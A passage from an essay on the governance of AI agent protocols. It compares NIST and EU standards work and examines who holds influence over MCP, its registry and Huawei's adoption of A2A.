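The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly supported standards that companies develop. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The initiative promotes industry-led standards, open protocols and security research. NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. The project would consider MCP and OAuth, among other standards. Companies generally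 don't have to follow NIST's guidance.

The EU has concentrated on the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support it, at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The standards cover subjects such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They don't define how an agent calls a tool, so they would not replace MCP.

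The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, small businesses and workers in European standards work, and MCP has no equivalent. These organisations don't have the same votes as national standards bodies, but they can keep up with technical discussions that their members don't have time to follow. The AAIF could fund similar groups without giving governments control of the protocol. France's competition authority has already called for open standards that no dominant company controls.

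Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, warns governments against choosing one protocol, because nobody knows which will work best and future agents may be able to translate between several. This is a strong argument against requiring everyone to use MCP, but a much weaker one against rules on who can take part or how standards bodies handle patents, since those rules would apply to any protocol. Rinehart also quotes the economist John Horton, who wants people concerned about competition to act before industry practices settle.

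### Speed and concentrated influence

The best argument for fast, industry-led standards is that the people running large systems find problems early and can fix them. The stateless change to MCP supports this, since it drew on experience at Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face and was published as a specification in little more than a year. WebMCP has moved through a more open process and is still a draft. The comparison is unfair to WebMCP, though, because browser companies have more reason to wait, as they find it very hard to remove a feature once websites depend on it.

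The same change also shows the drawback of standardising early. Developers built on sessions for more than a year before the maintainers removed them. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News largely agreed that the new design was better but argued about what the change revealed, with some saying MCP should never have had sessions (InfoQ, 2026). A slower review might have caught the problem, though in 2024 few reviewers could have known how people would use agents.

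There is also good evidence that influence over MCP remains concentrated despite its open procedures. At least seven of the eight Core Maintainers work for companies that sell AI models, assistants or cloud services, not for newspapers, shops or consumer organisations. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the companion proposal that removed sessions, lists Alexander as both author and sponsor. The current rules reduce the concern about one person filling both roles by requiring a working group or the Core Maintainers together to sponsor a proposal.

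This doesn't show that Anthropic runs MCP for its own benefit. Engineers from rival companies have shaped major changes, and Anthropic needs those companies to keep using the protocol. The two leads could still influence decisions without using their veto, because people may not bother to propose changes they know the leads dislike.

### Why a vote on the specification isn't enough

Anthropic has more formal power over MCP than OpenAI does, but it can't make ChatGPT offer the garden shop's server. OpenAI has one known employee among the eight, but it alone decides which servers to put in ChatGPT's directory. For most shops, that decision probably matters more than any vote on the specification.

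The maintainers of MCP's public registry also have influence because they can remove a server from the list, although a host can still connect to an unlisted server. Development kit maintainers have another kind of control because they choose default settings, which can shape many servers regardless of what the specification advises.

Huawei's use of A2A shows how owning an operating system can add to a company's power over which standards developers use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, its built-in assistant, to communicate with agents inside apps on HarmonyOS. Developers who want Celia to pass tasks to their apps have to support A2A, regardless of who sits on its committees. They can propose a better protocol to the foundation, but Huawei decides whether Celia will use it.
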